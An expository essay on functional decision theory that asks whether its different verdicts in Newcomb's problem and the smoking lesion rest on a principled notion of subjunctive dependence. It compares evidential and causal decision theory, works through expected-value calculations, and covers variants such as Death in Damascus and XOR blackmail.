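# Functional Decision Theory's Distinction Between Predictors and Lesions, and Whether It Is Principled

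## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the theory that treats them differently

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of which act an agent should rationally choose, given what she believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose it as a rival to the two standard theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Philosophers have long compared those two by their answers to Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Followers of EDT can expect to do well in Newcomb's problem and badly in the smoking lesion, and followers of CDT the reverse. Followers of FDT can expect to do well in both. But many philosophers think the two problems have the same structure, and on that view anyone who answers them differently must explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor's prediction depends on how the agent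 decides, whereas a lesion is only correlated with what she does. The dispute is over whether this distinction is principled or whether they drew it to get the answers they needed.

### The two problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the older of the two puzzles, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that she would take only box B. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has made many such forecasts, and 99% of them were correct. The predictor has left, and the agent knows all of this, including that nothing she does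 now can change what is in box B.

The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking does no harm. Smokers there still get lung cancer more often than other people, because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who is deciding whether to smoke cannot observe whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her whether or not she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much she values an outcome.

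The two puzzles pay the same four amounts:

| | Box B is full / she escapes cancer | Box B is empty / she gets cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box / refrains | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes / smokes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Because it is hard to remember that smoking is harmless in the story, Yudkowsky (2010) used chewing gum instead in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the forerunner of FDT. In his version, a gene makes people prone both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers die far more often as a group because most of them carry the gene, but gum protects carriers and non-carriers alike, so few people who had seen these figures would give it up.

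### What EDT and CDT recommend

An agent who follows EDT chooses the act that would be the best news. For each act, she works out how well off she would expect to be if she learned that she had chosen it, counting every correlation between the act and the outcome, whatever its cause. In Newcomb's problem, the news that she takes one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and the news that she takes both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger sum when they discuss EDT, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.) In the smoking lesion, the news that she smokes is bad because smoking is a sign of the lesion. How bad it is depends on how strongly smoking is correlated with the lesion, which the story doesn't specify. Yudkowsky and Soares's model makes the correlation perfect,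 which gives the same two sums, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. With these payoffs, she would still refrain if her probability of having the lesion were only a little over a tenth of a percentage point higher given that she smokes than given that she does not.

An agent who follows CDT considers what her act would cause and holds everything else fixed. If *p* is her probability that box B is full, she expects *p* × $1,000,000 from taking only that box and $1,000 more from taking both. Her choice doesn't change what is in the box, so *p* is the same in both cases, and she does better by taking both whatever *p* is. If *p* is instead her chance of escaping cancer, she smokes by the same reasoning. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed one of the early versions of CDT in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry, they used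 "value" for how good an act is as news and "utility" for its power to achieve the agent's goals, and argued that an agent should choose by utility.

A competent predictor can follow the reasoning just given, so it will foresee that a CDT agent takes both boxes and will leave box B empty. CDT agents therefore tend to get only $1,000. CDT's defenders reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational.

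In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Wolfgang Schwarz observes that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are notoriously divided, while almost everyone agrees that refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion case is a mistake. This difference makes comparing the two puzzles especially useful to one side of the debate.

### The argument that the problems share one structure

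Gibbard and Harper's own example was King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do this and that their subjects often overthrow them, but also that the rulers' ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not their sending for other men's wives. Sending for the woman would therefore be a sign that he may be overthrown, but it wouldn't cause a revolt. Gibbard and Harper wrote that Newcomb's paradox "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", a line that Yudkowsky quotes.

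Yudkowsky and Soares make the point precise with a model of Newcomb's problem. The model has variables for the agent's predisposition, her act, the prediction, the prediction's accuracy, and the state of box B. They then relabel these variables.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| Predisposition: to one-box, or to two-box | Lesion: absent, or present |
| Accuracy: accurate, or inaccurate | Luck: unlucky, or lucky |
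| Prediction: one box, or two | Cancer: no, or yes |
| Box B: full, or empty | Death: alive, or dead |
| Act: take one box, or take both | Act: refrain, or smoke |

The payoffs stay the same. (The labels in the second row fit only people with the lesion; someone without it who is "unlucky" in this sense stays healthy.) The causal structure is also the same, since a predisposition causes both the agent's act and the prediction, just as a lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer. In each case, a background process that her physical act cannot affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000.

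EDT uses only probabilities and payoffs, and CDT adds the causal arrows. The relabelling preserves all of these, so it follows almost as a matter of logic that each theory must recommend corresponding acts in the two problems. An EDT agent one-boxes and refrains from smoking, while a CDT agent two-boxes and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper thought a rational agent could not consistently one-box and smoke. That certainly holds for any rule whose only inputs are probabilities, payoffs and causal arrows, so a rule that recommends one-boxing and smoking must take account of something else.

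In much of the later literature, the term "Newcomb problem" covers any case with this shared structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is the correlation between an inferior act and a good state that the act does not promote. By that definition, the smoking case is a Newcomb problem. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern introduces Newcomb problems in general with a smoking story that has no predictor, which he calls Big Tobacco's Dream.

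The "tickle defence", the best-known attempt to rescue EDT, changes its answers to both problems, so EDT still treats them alike. According to the defence, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and an agent can feel whether she has the craving. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so she may as well smoke. Schwarz doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires so well. Yudkowsky notes that proponents of the defence, who assume she does, believe the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

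Two-boxers can turn this into an argument. Refraining from smoking is plainly wrong, and one-boxing is the same choice under another description, so one-boxing is wrong too, however much money one-boxers make. Nozick, a two-boxer himself, asked his opponents what difference between the cases makes it right to pass up the sure gain in one but not in the other. But in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he also warns against forcing a decision in an unclear case by pointing to a clear one and challenging people to say how they differ. If the cases really are alike, anyone who argues this way must also explain why only one of them is clear. So failing to answer Nozick's question would not have proved two-boxing right, though it would have left one-boxers who smoke without a theory connecting their two opinions.

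### How FDT separates them

FDT is meant to treat the two problems differently. An agent who follows it regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, her decision function, which maps beliefs, goals and observations to an act. She asks which output would go with the best outcome. When she imagines a given output, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on it, in a sense that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, and holds everything else fixed. Newcomb's predictor forecasts her choice by modelling how she reasons, so when she imagines her function returning "take both", she also imagines a different forecast. She compares $11,000 for taking both boxes with $990,000 for taking one, and takes one. The cancer involves no model of her reasoning, so when she imagines her function returning "smoke", she keeps her chance of cancer the same. She therefore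 finds smoking the better option and smokes.

An FDT agent may have exactly the same beliefs about physics as a CDT agent, and she does not believe that her choice retroactively causes the box to be filled. They differ in what they hold fixed when they imagine choosing otherwise. The CDT agent varies her physical act and its effects, while the FDT agent varies the output of her decision function and whatever depends on it, including the forecast.

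Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the relabelling fails for FDT. The EDT agent can reuse her probabilities from Newcomb's problem in the smoking case, and the CDT agent can reuse her causal diagram. The FDT agent cannot reuse her dependency graph, which shows which variables change when her function's output changes. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, changing the output changes both her act and the prediction, but in her graph for the smoking lesion, it changes her act and not whether she gets cancer.

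The agent applies the same rule in both cases, and in that sense Yudkowsky and Soares are right that FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking under a single rule. But the verdicts differ because the graphs differ, and the agent needs a graph before she can apply the rule. If the graph had an arrow from her decision function to the cancer, she should refrain from smoking under the same rule. The difference Nozick asked for must therefore lie in whatever justifies drawing an arrow to the prediction but not to the cancer.

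### What "principled" means

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT lets an agent do better than EDT and CDT "in a principled and routinized manner", with no need for "ad-hoc adjustments" from one problem to the next. They contrast this with judicious switching, in which a person could beat both older theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. Someone could, for example, keep a list that assigns Newcomb's problem to EDT and the smoking lesion to CDT. She would one-box and smoke, and on these two problems she would do exactly as well as an FDT agent. If FDT is principled, it must have something that her list lacks, and three questions can test whether it does.

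*Can the rule be stated without mentioning the verdicts it should give?* The list fails this test because it contains only verdicts. A version of FDT consisting only of the instruction "let the prediction vary and hold the cancer fixed" would fail for the same reason. FDT passes only if someone who had never heard of either puzzle could learn what "depends" means and apply it.

A principled distinction should settle cases that were not used in framing it. Predictors and lesions are so different that almost any rule will separate them. But suppose a predictor never models anyone's reasoning and only checks for a gene that one-boxers tend to have. The set-up is Newcomb's, but the method of prediction is more like the lesion. A principled rule classifies this case for a reason that its proponents could have given beforehand, without first asking which answer they wanted.

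*Is there a reason to care about the distinction apart from those verdicts?* A rule can be clear and complete even if there is no reason to follow it. For example, a rule could hold fixed everything inside the agent's body and let everything outside it that correlates with her act vary. This rule can be stated without reference to the verdicts, and it would settle many new cases. Under it she one-boxes, because the prediction is outside her, and smokes, because the cancer is inside. But nobody has any reason to think that the boundary of her body affects what it is rational to do. Levinstein and Soares claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT has a "strong theoretical motivation" beyond its success with particular puzzles. The body rule lacks a motivation of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares's first candidate for such a motivation is that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself in advance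 to take one box but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

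## What it means for a prediction to depend on a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the contrast between the two bindings that the problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision. They say the difference is that the prediction, unlike the cancer, subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function. They chose the name "subjunctive dependence" to distinguish this relation from both causal dependence and statistical correlation.

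### Two calculators and a scribe

In functional decision theory, when two physical systems compute the same function, "their behaviors 'subjunctively depend' upon that function." A function here is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input, as addition gives 7336 for 6288 and 1048. If people on opposite sides of the globe enter that sum into working calculators, both will display 7336, even if one runs on gears and the other on a chip. Anyone who has seen one display can be fairly sure of the other, though no signal passes between them. The calculators agree because each depends on addition, not because either depends on the other. Newcomb's predictor and the agent are supposed to agree for the same kind of reason, with both depending on the agent's decision function.

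Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without a common cause. They accept that any two calculators on Earth agree because of a shared history, since the people who built them learned the same arithmetic. But they also imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. Those two would also agree, even though they share no history.

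The next example is a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down its output. What she writes depends causally on the calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also depends subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. This matters for FDT because an agent must still take account of the ordinary effects of her acts. If her function returned "smoke", her body would smoke and she would get the $1,000 worth of pleasure, and an FDT agent counts this just as a CDT agent does. Where an act is correlated only with its own effects, FDT, CDT and EDT all recommend the same act.

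The scribe doesn't fit the definition, however. She copies a number and need not be able to add, so she and the calculator are not computing the same function. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, describes the relation more loosely, as two processes that "involve the same calculation", and notes that this can come about through causation, as when one person works out an equation and tells another the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the scribe by asking whether she would have written something else if the output had been different. This test also covers the two calculators, so it better states the relation they have in mind, but it is harder to apply. It is usually possible to find out whether two machines both add. Applying the test requires already knowing what else would be different if the output were, which the definition was meant to establish.

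### How much error the relation can survive

Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, so a prediction must be able to depend on a decision function and still sometimes be wrong. Similarly, when two calculators do the same calculation, a cosmic ray might strike a circuit and change the output, or the observer might hallucinate the number. One display is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence about the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the interdependence is weaker but still there.

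An FDT agent includes the weaker relation in her expected-payoff calculation. Suppose the prediction matches her function's output with probability *r*. Then the output "take one box" has an expected payoff of *r* × $1,000,000, and "take both" has one of (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better whenever *r* is above 0.5005. Even a crude model of her reasoning that is right 51% of the time would be enough, since the expected payoffs would be $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for both. If the prediction did not depend on her function at all, she would take both boxes however good the predictor's record was. So with these payoffs, whether the prediction depends on her function matters much more than how strongly it does.

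Yudkowsky and Soares write that the prediction and the act are "logically constrained to be equivalent" insofar as the predictor made no errors. If an error is just a false prediction, this is true of every predictor, even one that tosses a coin, because any prediction that isn't false matches the act. The claim distinguishes Newcomb's predictor from others only if "error" means a mistake in working out the agent's function, like a calculator's mistake in working out a sum. Only a predictor that was working out the function can make that kind of mistake, and a record of 99% correct predictions does not establish that Newcomb's predictor was doing so.

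### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for treating the predictor and the lesion differently can now be set out in full.

1. Newcomb's predictor bases its prediction on an accurate representation of the agent's decision function.
2. An accurate representation of a function must agree with the function, as working calculators must agree on a sum.
3. So when the agent imagines her function returning a different act, she must also imagine a different prediction.
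4. A lesion contains no representation of her decision function.
5. So when she imagines her function returning a different act, she should hold her chance of cancer fixed.

The comparison with arithmetic supports the first three steps. A two-boxer says that if she had taken one box, the prediction would have been the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The fact that the prediction came first doesn't help the two-boxer, because a function always returns the same output for the same input. But if her function is like arithmetic and in fact returns "take one box", then "my function returns 'take both'" is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, complains that there are no good models of how to suppose such a thing. This problem affects what she may conclude about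 the cancer as well as the prediction.

The inference from step 4 to step 5 needs a further premise. The scribe's page doesn't represent addition, but its contents still vary with the calculator's output, so the lack of a representation is not enough reason to hold something fixed. The smoking story rules out this kind of dependence by stipulating that smoking does not cause cancer. But perhaps a correlation due to a common cause should count in its own right, as it does for an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by saying that an FDT agent imagines changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her procedure's output. They defend the exclusion separately, with cases in which EDT seems to go wrong. The calculator example cannot support it, because it is evidence only that some correlations between things that don't cause each other should count, and leaves open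 whether others should too.

The premises are also open to dispute. A predictor may predict accurately without representing anyone's reasoning, and it is not obvious what makes a physical process compute one function rather than another.

### Three ways of wording the test

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the relation in different terms in different places. They define it as two systems computing the same function. In their account of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. When they state the basic intuition behind FDT, they say that predictors, unlike lesions, in some respect "depend upon an agent's future action".

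These descriptions don't always apply together, even in Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twin computes the agent's decision function by making her own decision, and she doesn't need a model of anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent" but has an accurate mental representation of that function. Read strictly, their definition therefore excludes the case they introduced it for. The natural repair is to say that part of the predictor computes the function, and they suggest this when they write that the agent has, in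 effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind.

| | Computes the agent's function? | Contains an accurate model of her? | Depends on what she will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her psychological twin | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A predictor that simulates her | In part of it | Yes | Yes |
| A scribe who records her choice | No | No | Yes |
| A note with the words "has the gene" | No | Of her body, not her reasoning | No |
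| The lesion | No | No | No |

The note in the fourth row tests the wording about models. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation to be "a mental model, a set of notes on scratch-paper", or a computer simulation. Notes clearly qualify if the predictor writes down the agent's beliefs and goals and works through her reasoning line by line, because it is then computing her function. A note with only the words "follows FDT" might also qualify, provided the predictor then works out what FDT recommends. But suppose the note has only the words "has the gene", and 99% of people with the gene take both boxes. The note is accurate and about her, and the predictor bases its prediction on it, but neither the note nor the predictor's thinking goes through her reasons for choosing.

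Whether this note counts depends on what has to be modeled. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes speak of an accurate model "of the agent" and sometimes of an accurate representation of her decision function. If a model of the agent is enough, the note counts and she should take one box, but if the model has to represent her decision function, the note does not count and she should take both.

The smoking case gives a reason to require a representation of the agent's decision function, and not just an "accurate model of the agent." Imagine a clinic that tests everyone for the lesion and pays $1,000,000 to each person whose chart is marked "no lesion." The chart accurately records a fact about the patient. If that were enough, an FDT agent would have to give up smoking to get the payment, even though she would not give it up when the same lesion threatens her life directly. Recording the lesion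 on a chart should not change her decision.

The wording about future action has a different weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares set out to explain the claim that the prediction depends in some sense on what the agent will do and the cancer does not, so that claim can't also be the test that decides new cases. The wording also conflates the act with the function's output. Suppose the agent's function returns "take one box" and a muscle spasm makes her grab both. A predictor that modelled her reasoning perfectly will have predicted one box, which matches the output but not the act. A predictor that knew only about her spasms might get the act right without knowing anything about the output. FDT is concerned with the output, and Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and to speak only of what would happen if FDT gave a different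 output.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, offers a restatement that avoids both problems. He treats the output of the agent's decision algorithm as "causally (or explanatorily) upstream" of her decision. In effect, the output is a common cause of the decision and the prediction, since the predictor has some reliable indicator of how her algorithm behaves. The algorithm does not cause or explain a lesion she has had since birth, so her chance of having it stays the same whatever the algorithm recommends. This version requires only that the output help explain the prediction, so the predictor need not contain a model of the agent. It also gives the relation a direction, which "computing the same function" lacks, and it rules out the note about the gene so long as her algorithm does not explain why she has the gene. But it relies on a notion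 of explanation in which a mathematical fact can explain a physical event, and on a clear idea of what her algorithm is. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, observes that FDT's proponents say little about what the algorithm is.

### The pink calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares give one example of a correlation that does not count as subjunctive dependence. The calculator in Paris is pink and so, by coincidence, is another in Tokyo. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink. They call this "mere statistical correlation", and elsewhere they call the correlation between smoking and cancer "merely statistical" too.

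The lesion case differs from the calculator case because a lesion produces both smoking and cancer, whereas nothing connects the calculators' colours. Seeing a stranger smoke is therefore a reason to expect that the stranger will get cancer, but learning that a third calculator in Paris was pink would be no reason to expect another pink one in Tokyo. According to *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears only once we fix whether the person has the lesion. An agent who doesn't know whether she has it cannot dismiss the correlation as an accident. EDT's defenders never claimed that she should take account of accidental correlations. They care about correlations she can expect to continue, including the one between smoking and cancer.

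A better example would have a common cause. Suppose both calculators are pink because they come from one factory that used a single batch of dye. If the scribe had bought a green calculator from another maker, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because the purchase came after the dyeing. This is the answer Yudkowsky and Soares want. But if the scribe's own calculator had left the factory green, perhaps the factory would have used a different batch, and the one in Tokyo would have been green too. The answer therefore depends on where in the history we imagine the change.

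The same choice arises for the smoker. She should imagine a higher chance of cancer if she imagines smoking because she has the lesion, but not if she imagines only that her deliberation comes out differently. Under FDT, she should imagine the second. The pink calculators example doesn't justify this, because when a correlation is a mere coincidence, the answer is the same either way. The example of calculators on different sides of the universe doesn't justify it either, because it is meant to show that there can be dependence without a common cause. To justify ignoring the lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares need an example of a common cause without dependence, and they have no uncontroversial one.

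### Levinstein and Soares's version

FDT's proponents changed their wording as they revised their work. In the 2017 conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein say that good predictors use "the same or similar decision procedures" as the agent, and that Newcomb's predictor must run an algorithm very highly correlated with the agent's. This is close to the shared-function definition, but adds similarity to allow for imperfect models.

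The manuscript of the 2020 journal article, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, drops that requirement. In its main example, Death has promised to meet a man tomorrow and has already predicted where he will be. The man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares now say that Death need not run a copy of the man's reasoning. He may just look the man up in an appointment book that lists where everyone will be. If Death is reliable, then "regardless of the means he employs", his decision depends on the output of the man's algorithm. On their account, the entry is "Damascus" because the man's procedure outputs "stay".

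This covers many more predictors than the earlier wording, but it seems to make reliability sufficient for dependence, which Levinstein and Soares deny a few pages later. They suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that an FDT agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. They say she will see no dependence between her algorithm's output and the prediction and will take both boxes, so how the predictor makes its prediction does matter.

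Levinstein and Soares could reply that the eye-colour predictor isn't reliable in the relevant sense. It is right about most blue-eyed people, but it would be wrong about this agent if she took one box. A reliable predictor would then be one that would have been right whichever act her algorithm had returned. This distinguishes the appointment book from eye colour, but being right whichever act her algorithm returns is just what it means for the prediction to depend on the output. Reliability in this sense therefore can't be independent evidence of dependence. To find out whether the appointment book's prediction depends on the output, we would need to know how the entries got there, which Levinstein and Soares leave open.

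Stephen Casper, in *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, also finds the "same function" definition too narrow, and proposes a test that doesn't require looking inside the predictor. Roughly, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it would still match her acts whatever source code someone chose to give her. A prediction based on eye colour fails, because new code would change what a blue-eyed agent does without changing the prediction. Someone could run this test on artificial agents, but the result depends on when the code changes. If it changes after the prediction, even a perfect simulation fails, because the predictor simulated the old code. If it changes before, a good simulation passes, but because the new code causes a new prediction, and a CDT agent choosing code in advance would care about that too. An FDT agent facing the boxes instead keeps her function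 fixed and imagines it giving a different output.

In a note to the eye-colour case, Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm. They add that the agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. But these probabilities can be identical in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Once she knows her predisposition, her act is no further evidence about the prediction, just as smoking is no further evidence about the cancer once she knows whether she has the lesion. To draw different graphs for the two problems, she must already know that the predisposition stands for her function's output and that the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares require someone to supply the graph, and describe learning its structure from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of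 FDT.

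## How the theory calculates its answer in the smoking lesion

An agent with a dependency graph can work out what FDT recommends by a fixed procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares state this procedure in their equation (4), which they adapt from a formula for CDT.

### The formulas for CDT and FDT

The CDT formula uses causal graphs of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An arrow from one variable to another in such a graph means that the first directly affects the second. A CDT agent chooses the act *a* that gives the highest value of

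E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the utility she expects under the conditions listed after the bar. ACT is her physical act. OBS = *x* means that she has updated her probabilities on her observation *x*. The term do(ACT = *a*) stands for an imagined intervention in which she sets her act to *a* and recalculates every variable she can reach by following the arrows out of it. She leaves everything else unchanged, including the causes of her act, so she learns nothing about those causes by imagining that she smokes.

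An FDT agent chooses the *a* that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the act that FDT recommends to an agent with her probability distribution *P*, dependency graph *G* and observations *x*. It is a mathematical quantity, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, and her model of the world needs a variable for it. That variable's name refers to the model containing it, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can have a variable for the output before she knows its value, and that a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build structures that describe themselves.

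The formulas differ mainly in what the agent intervenes on, which is her physical act in CDT and the output of her function in FDT. A CDT agent who observes something also revises her probabilities before comparing acts, while an FDT agent keeps her earlier probabilities and varies the output that her function gives for that observation. This second difference does not matter in Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion, where the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, but it matters when a predictor decides what she will see.

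Yudkowsky and Soares first sketch a version of FDT that replaces the "do" operator with one that would take any mathematical statement, true or false, and describe how the world would be if the statement were true. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they instead assume a graph that already specifies what else would change if FDT's output changed.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Arrows run from the function's output to the act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to box B, so setting the output also changes the probability that the box is full. A CDT agent intervenes at the act, which has no arrow to the prediction, so that probability doesn't change.

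An FDT agent who has finished this calculation expects to take one box, and is therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no reason for her to change her mind and take the other $1,000 as well, because she cannot use the 99% figure when she considers taking both boxes. To consider that option, she must set the output to "take both", and in that hypothetical box B is probably empty.

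### Two utility functions and two decision functions

The smoking lesion needs a more complicated model because the lesion makes people love smoking. What FDT recommends depends on what an agent wants, so people with and without the lesion are running different calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give the agent one of two utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Each utility function yields its own decision function, and the lesion determines which one's output controls her act. She cannot tell which of the two she is running.

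Consider an agent who does have the lesion but doesn't know it. Let *p* be her probability that she has it, and *q* her probability that the other function would return "smoke". If she has the lesion, she has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000. If she doesn't, the chance is 99%, worth $990,000. The graph has an arrow from the lesion to the cancer but none from either function's output. When she varies the output of her own function, she gets these payoffs:

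| Output of her function | If she has the lesion (probability *p*) | If she does not (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoke" | $10,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 + *q* × $1,000 |
| "Refrain" | $10,000 | $990,000 + *q* × $1,000 |

The last column is the same in both rows because, if she has no lesion, the other function controls what she does. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than refraining. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0, "smoke" is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000, or $500,500, and "refrain" is worth $500,000. She smokes, as she would for any *p* above zero.

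An agent without the lesion does the same calculation with smoking worth −$1 and finds that refraining is better by (1 − *p*) × $1. So the correct value of *q* is 0. A CDT agent with the lesion would also smoke, but she would calculate the advantage as the full $1,000, because she sets her act directly and doesn't consider which function controls it.

### What the choice reveals about the lesion

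In this model, FDT agents smoke if and only if they have the lesion. An FDT agent who started with *p* at 0.5 and then noticed herself lighting a cigarette could therefore infer that she had the lesion, and her chance of escaping cancer would drop from 50% to 1%. An EDT agent would count this drop against smoking.

An FDT agent ignores this information because she varies only the output of her function and holds fixed which function she is running. She asks what would happen if this function returned "refrain", not what would happen if she were running the function of someone without the lesion. Her probability of having the lesion is therefore *p* whether the function returns "smoke" or "refrain".

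Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem differently at this point. In CDT's model of that problem, the agent's predisposition is the common cause of her act and the prediction. To build the FDT graph, they replace the predisposition with the output of her function, so when she varies the output she varies the common cause. In the smoking case they keep the lesion as a separate variable and add the two outputs beside it. Suppose they had treated the predisposition like the lesion, as a switch between two functions, and had drawn the arrow to the prediction from the switch. Varying the output would then have left the prediction unchanged, and the same formula would have recommended taking both boxes. Their reason for the difference is that the predictor models her reasoning and the lesion doesn't, but they have to apply that reason before they use the formula.

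*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which discusses FDT's forerunner, reaches the same verdict differently. Under the earlier theory, the agent first accounts for everything she knows about the starting conditions of her own calculation, including her utility function. If she values smoking, she can see this and concludes that she has the gene. In the numbers used above, *p* becomes 1, and she compares $11,000 for smoking with $10,000 for refraining. The theory therefore has the tickle defence built in. An agent who can't observe her own utility function is, according to the same discussion, "taking a step outside the timeless decision theory as formulated". The 2017 model covers that agent, although Yudkowsky and Soares concede that her ignorance of her own desires is contrived, and they end by advising philosophers to drop the problem.

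A lesion might also affect how people decide instead of what they want. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, separates the two cases and argues that FDT should recommend smoking in both. Other people may share the agent's decision function, but their actions do not affect her health. Only her own instance of the function matters to her, so choosing the function's output is equivalent to choosing the act. The 2017 model supports Neal's reading because, in that model, a lesion that changes her desires already changes which function she runs.

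### Adding an arrow to the cancer

The theory's answer changes if someone draws an arrow from the function's output to the cancer, as strong as the arrow to the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the chance of cancer is 99% if the output is "smoke" and 1% if it is "refrain". Suppose also, for simplicity, that this function certainly controls her act. The expected payoffs are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, $11,000 for "smoke" and $990,000 for "refrain", so she refrains.

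The formula and payoffs are the same as before. A much weaker arrow would also have been enough, because the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point, as it is for an EDT agent.

The formula therefore works the same way for a predictor and a lesion, and only the graph distinguishes them. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the arrow to the cancer because, they write, the cancer "does not depend upon the output of the FDT procedure". But a missing arrow just means that there is no such dependence, so anyone who doubted that the arrow should be missing would need a further reason.

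### A blackmail letter and a termite infestation

In 2015, Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a puzzle called XOR blackmail, in which one variable depends on the agent's function and another does not. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts, without error, how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and would refuse. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". She receives the letter, which explains all this.

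An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she has them, and she would rather lose $1,000 than learn that she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this example to the smoking lesion because she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly, so the tickle defence cannot help her.

An FDT agent refuses to pay. In her graph, her function's output for the case where she sees the letter affects whether the blackmailer sends it, but not whether she has termites. Suppose that her probability of termites was 10% before the letter came. If her output is "pay", the letter arrives only when the house is clean, so her expected loss is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $100,900. If her output is "refuse", the letter arrives only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $100,000. A CDT agent also refuses, because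 paying would not remove any termites, but the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house has termites, the FDT agent believes that the letter would never have come. The CDT agent believes that she would still have received it and would have been $1,000 poorer, which would make the perfect predictor wrong.

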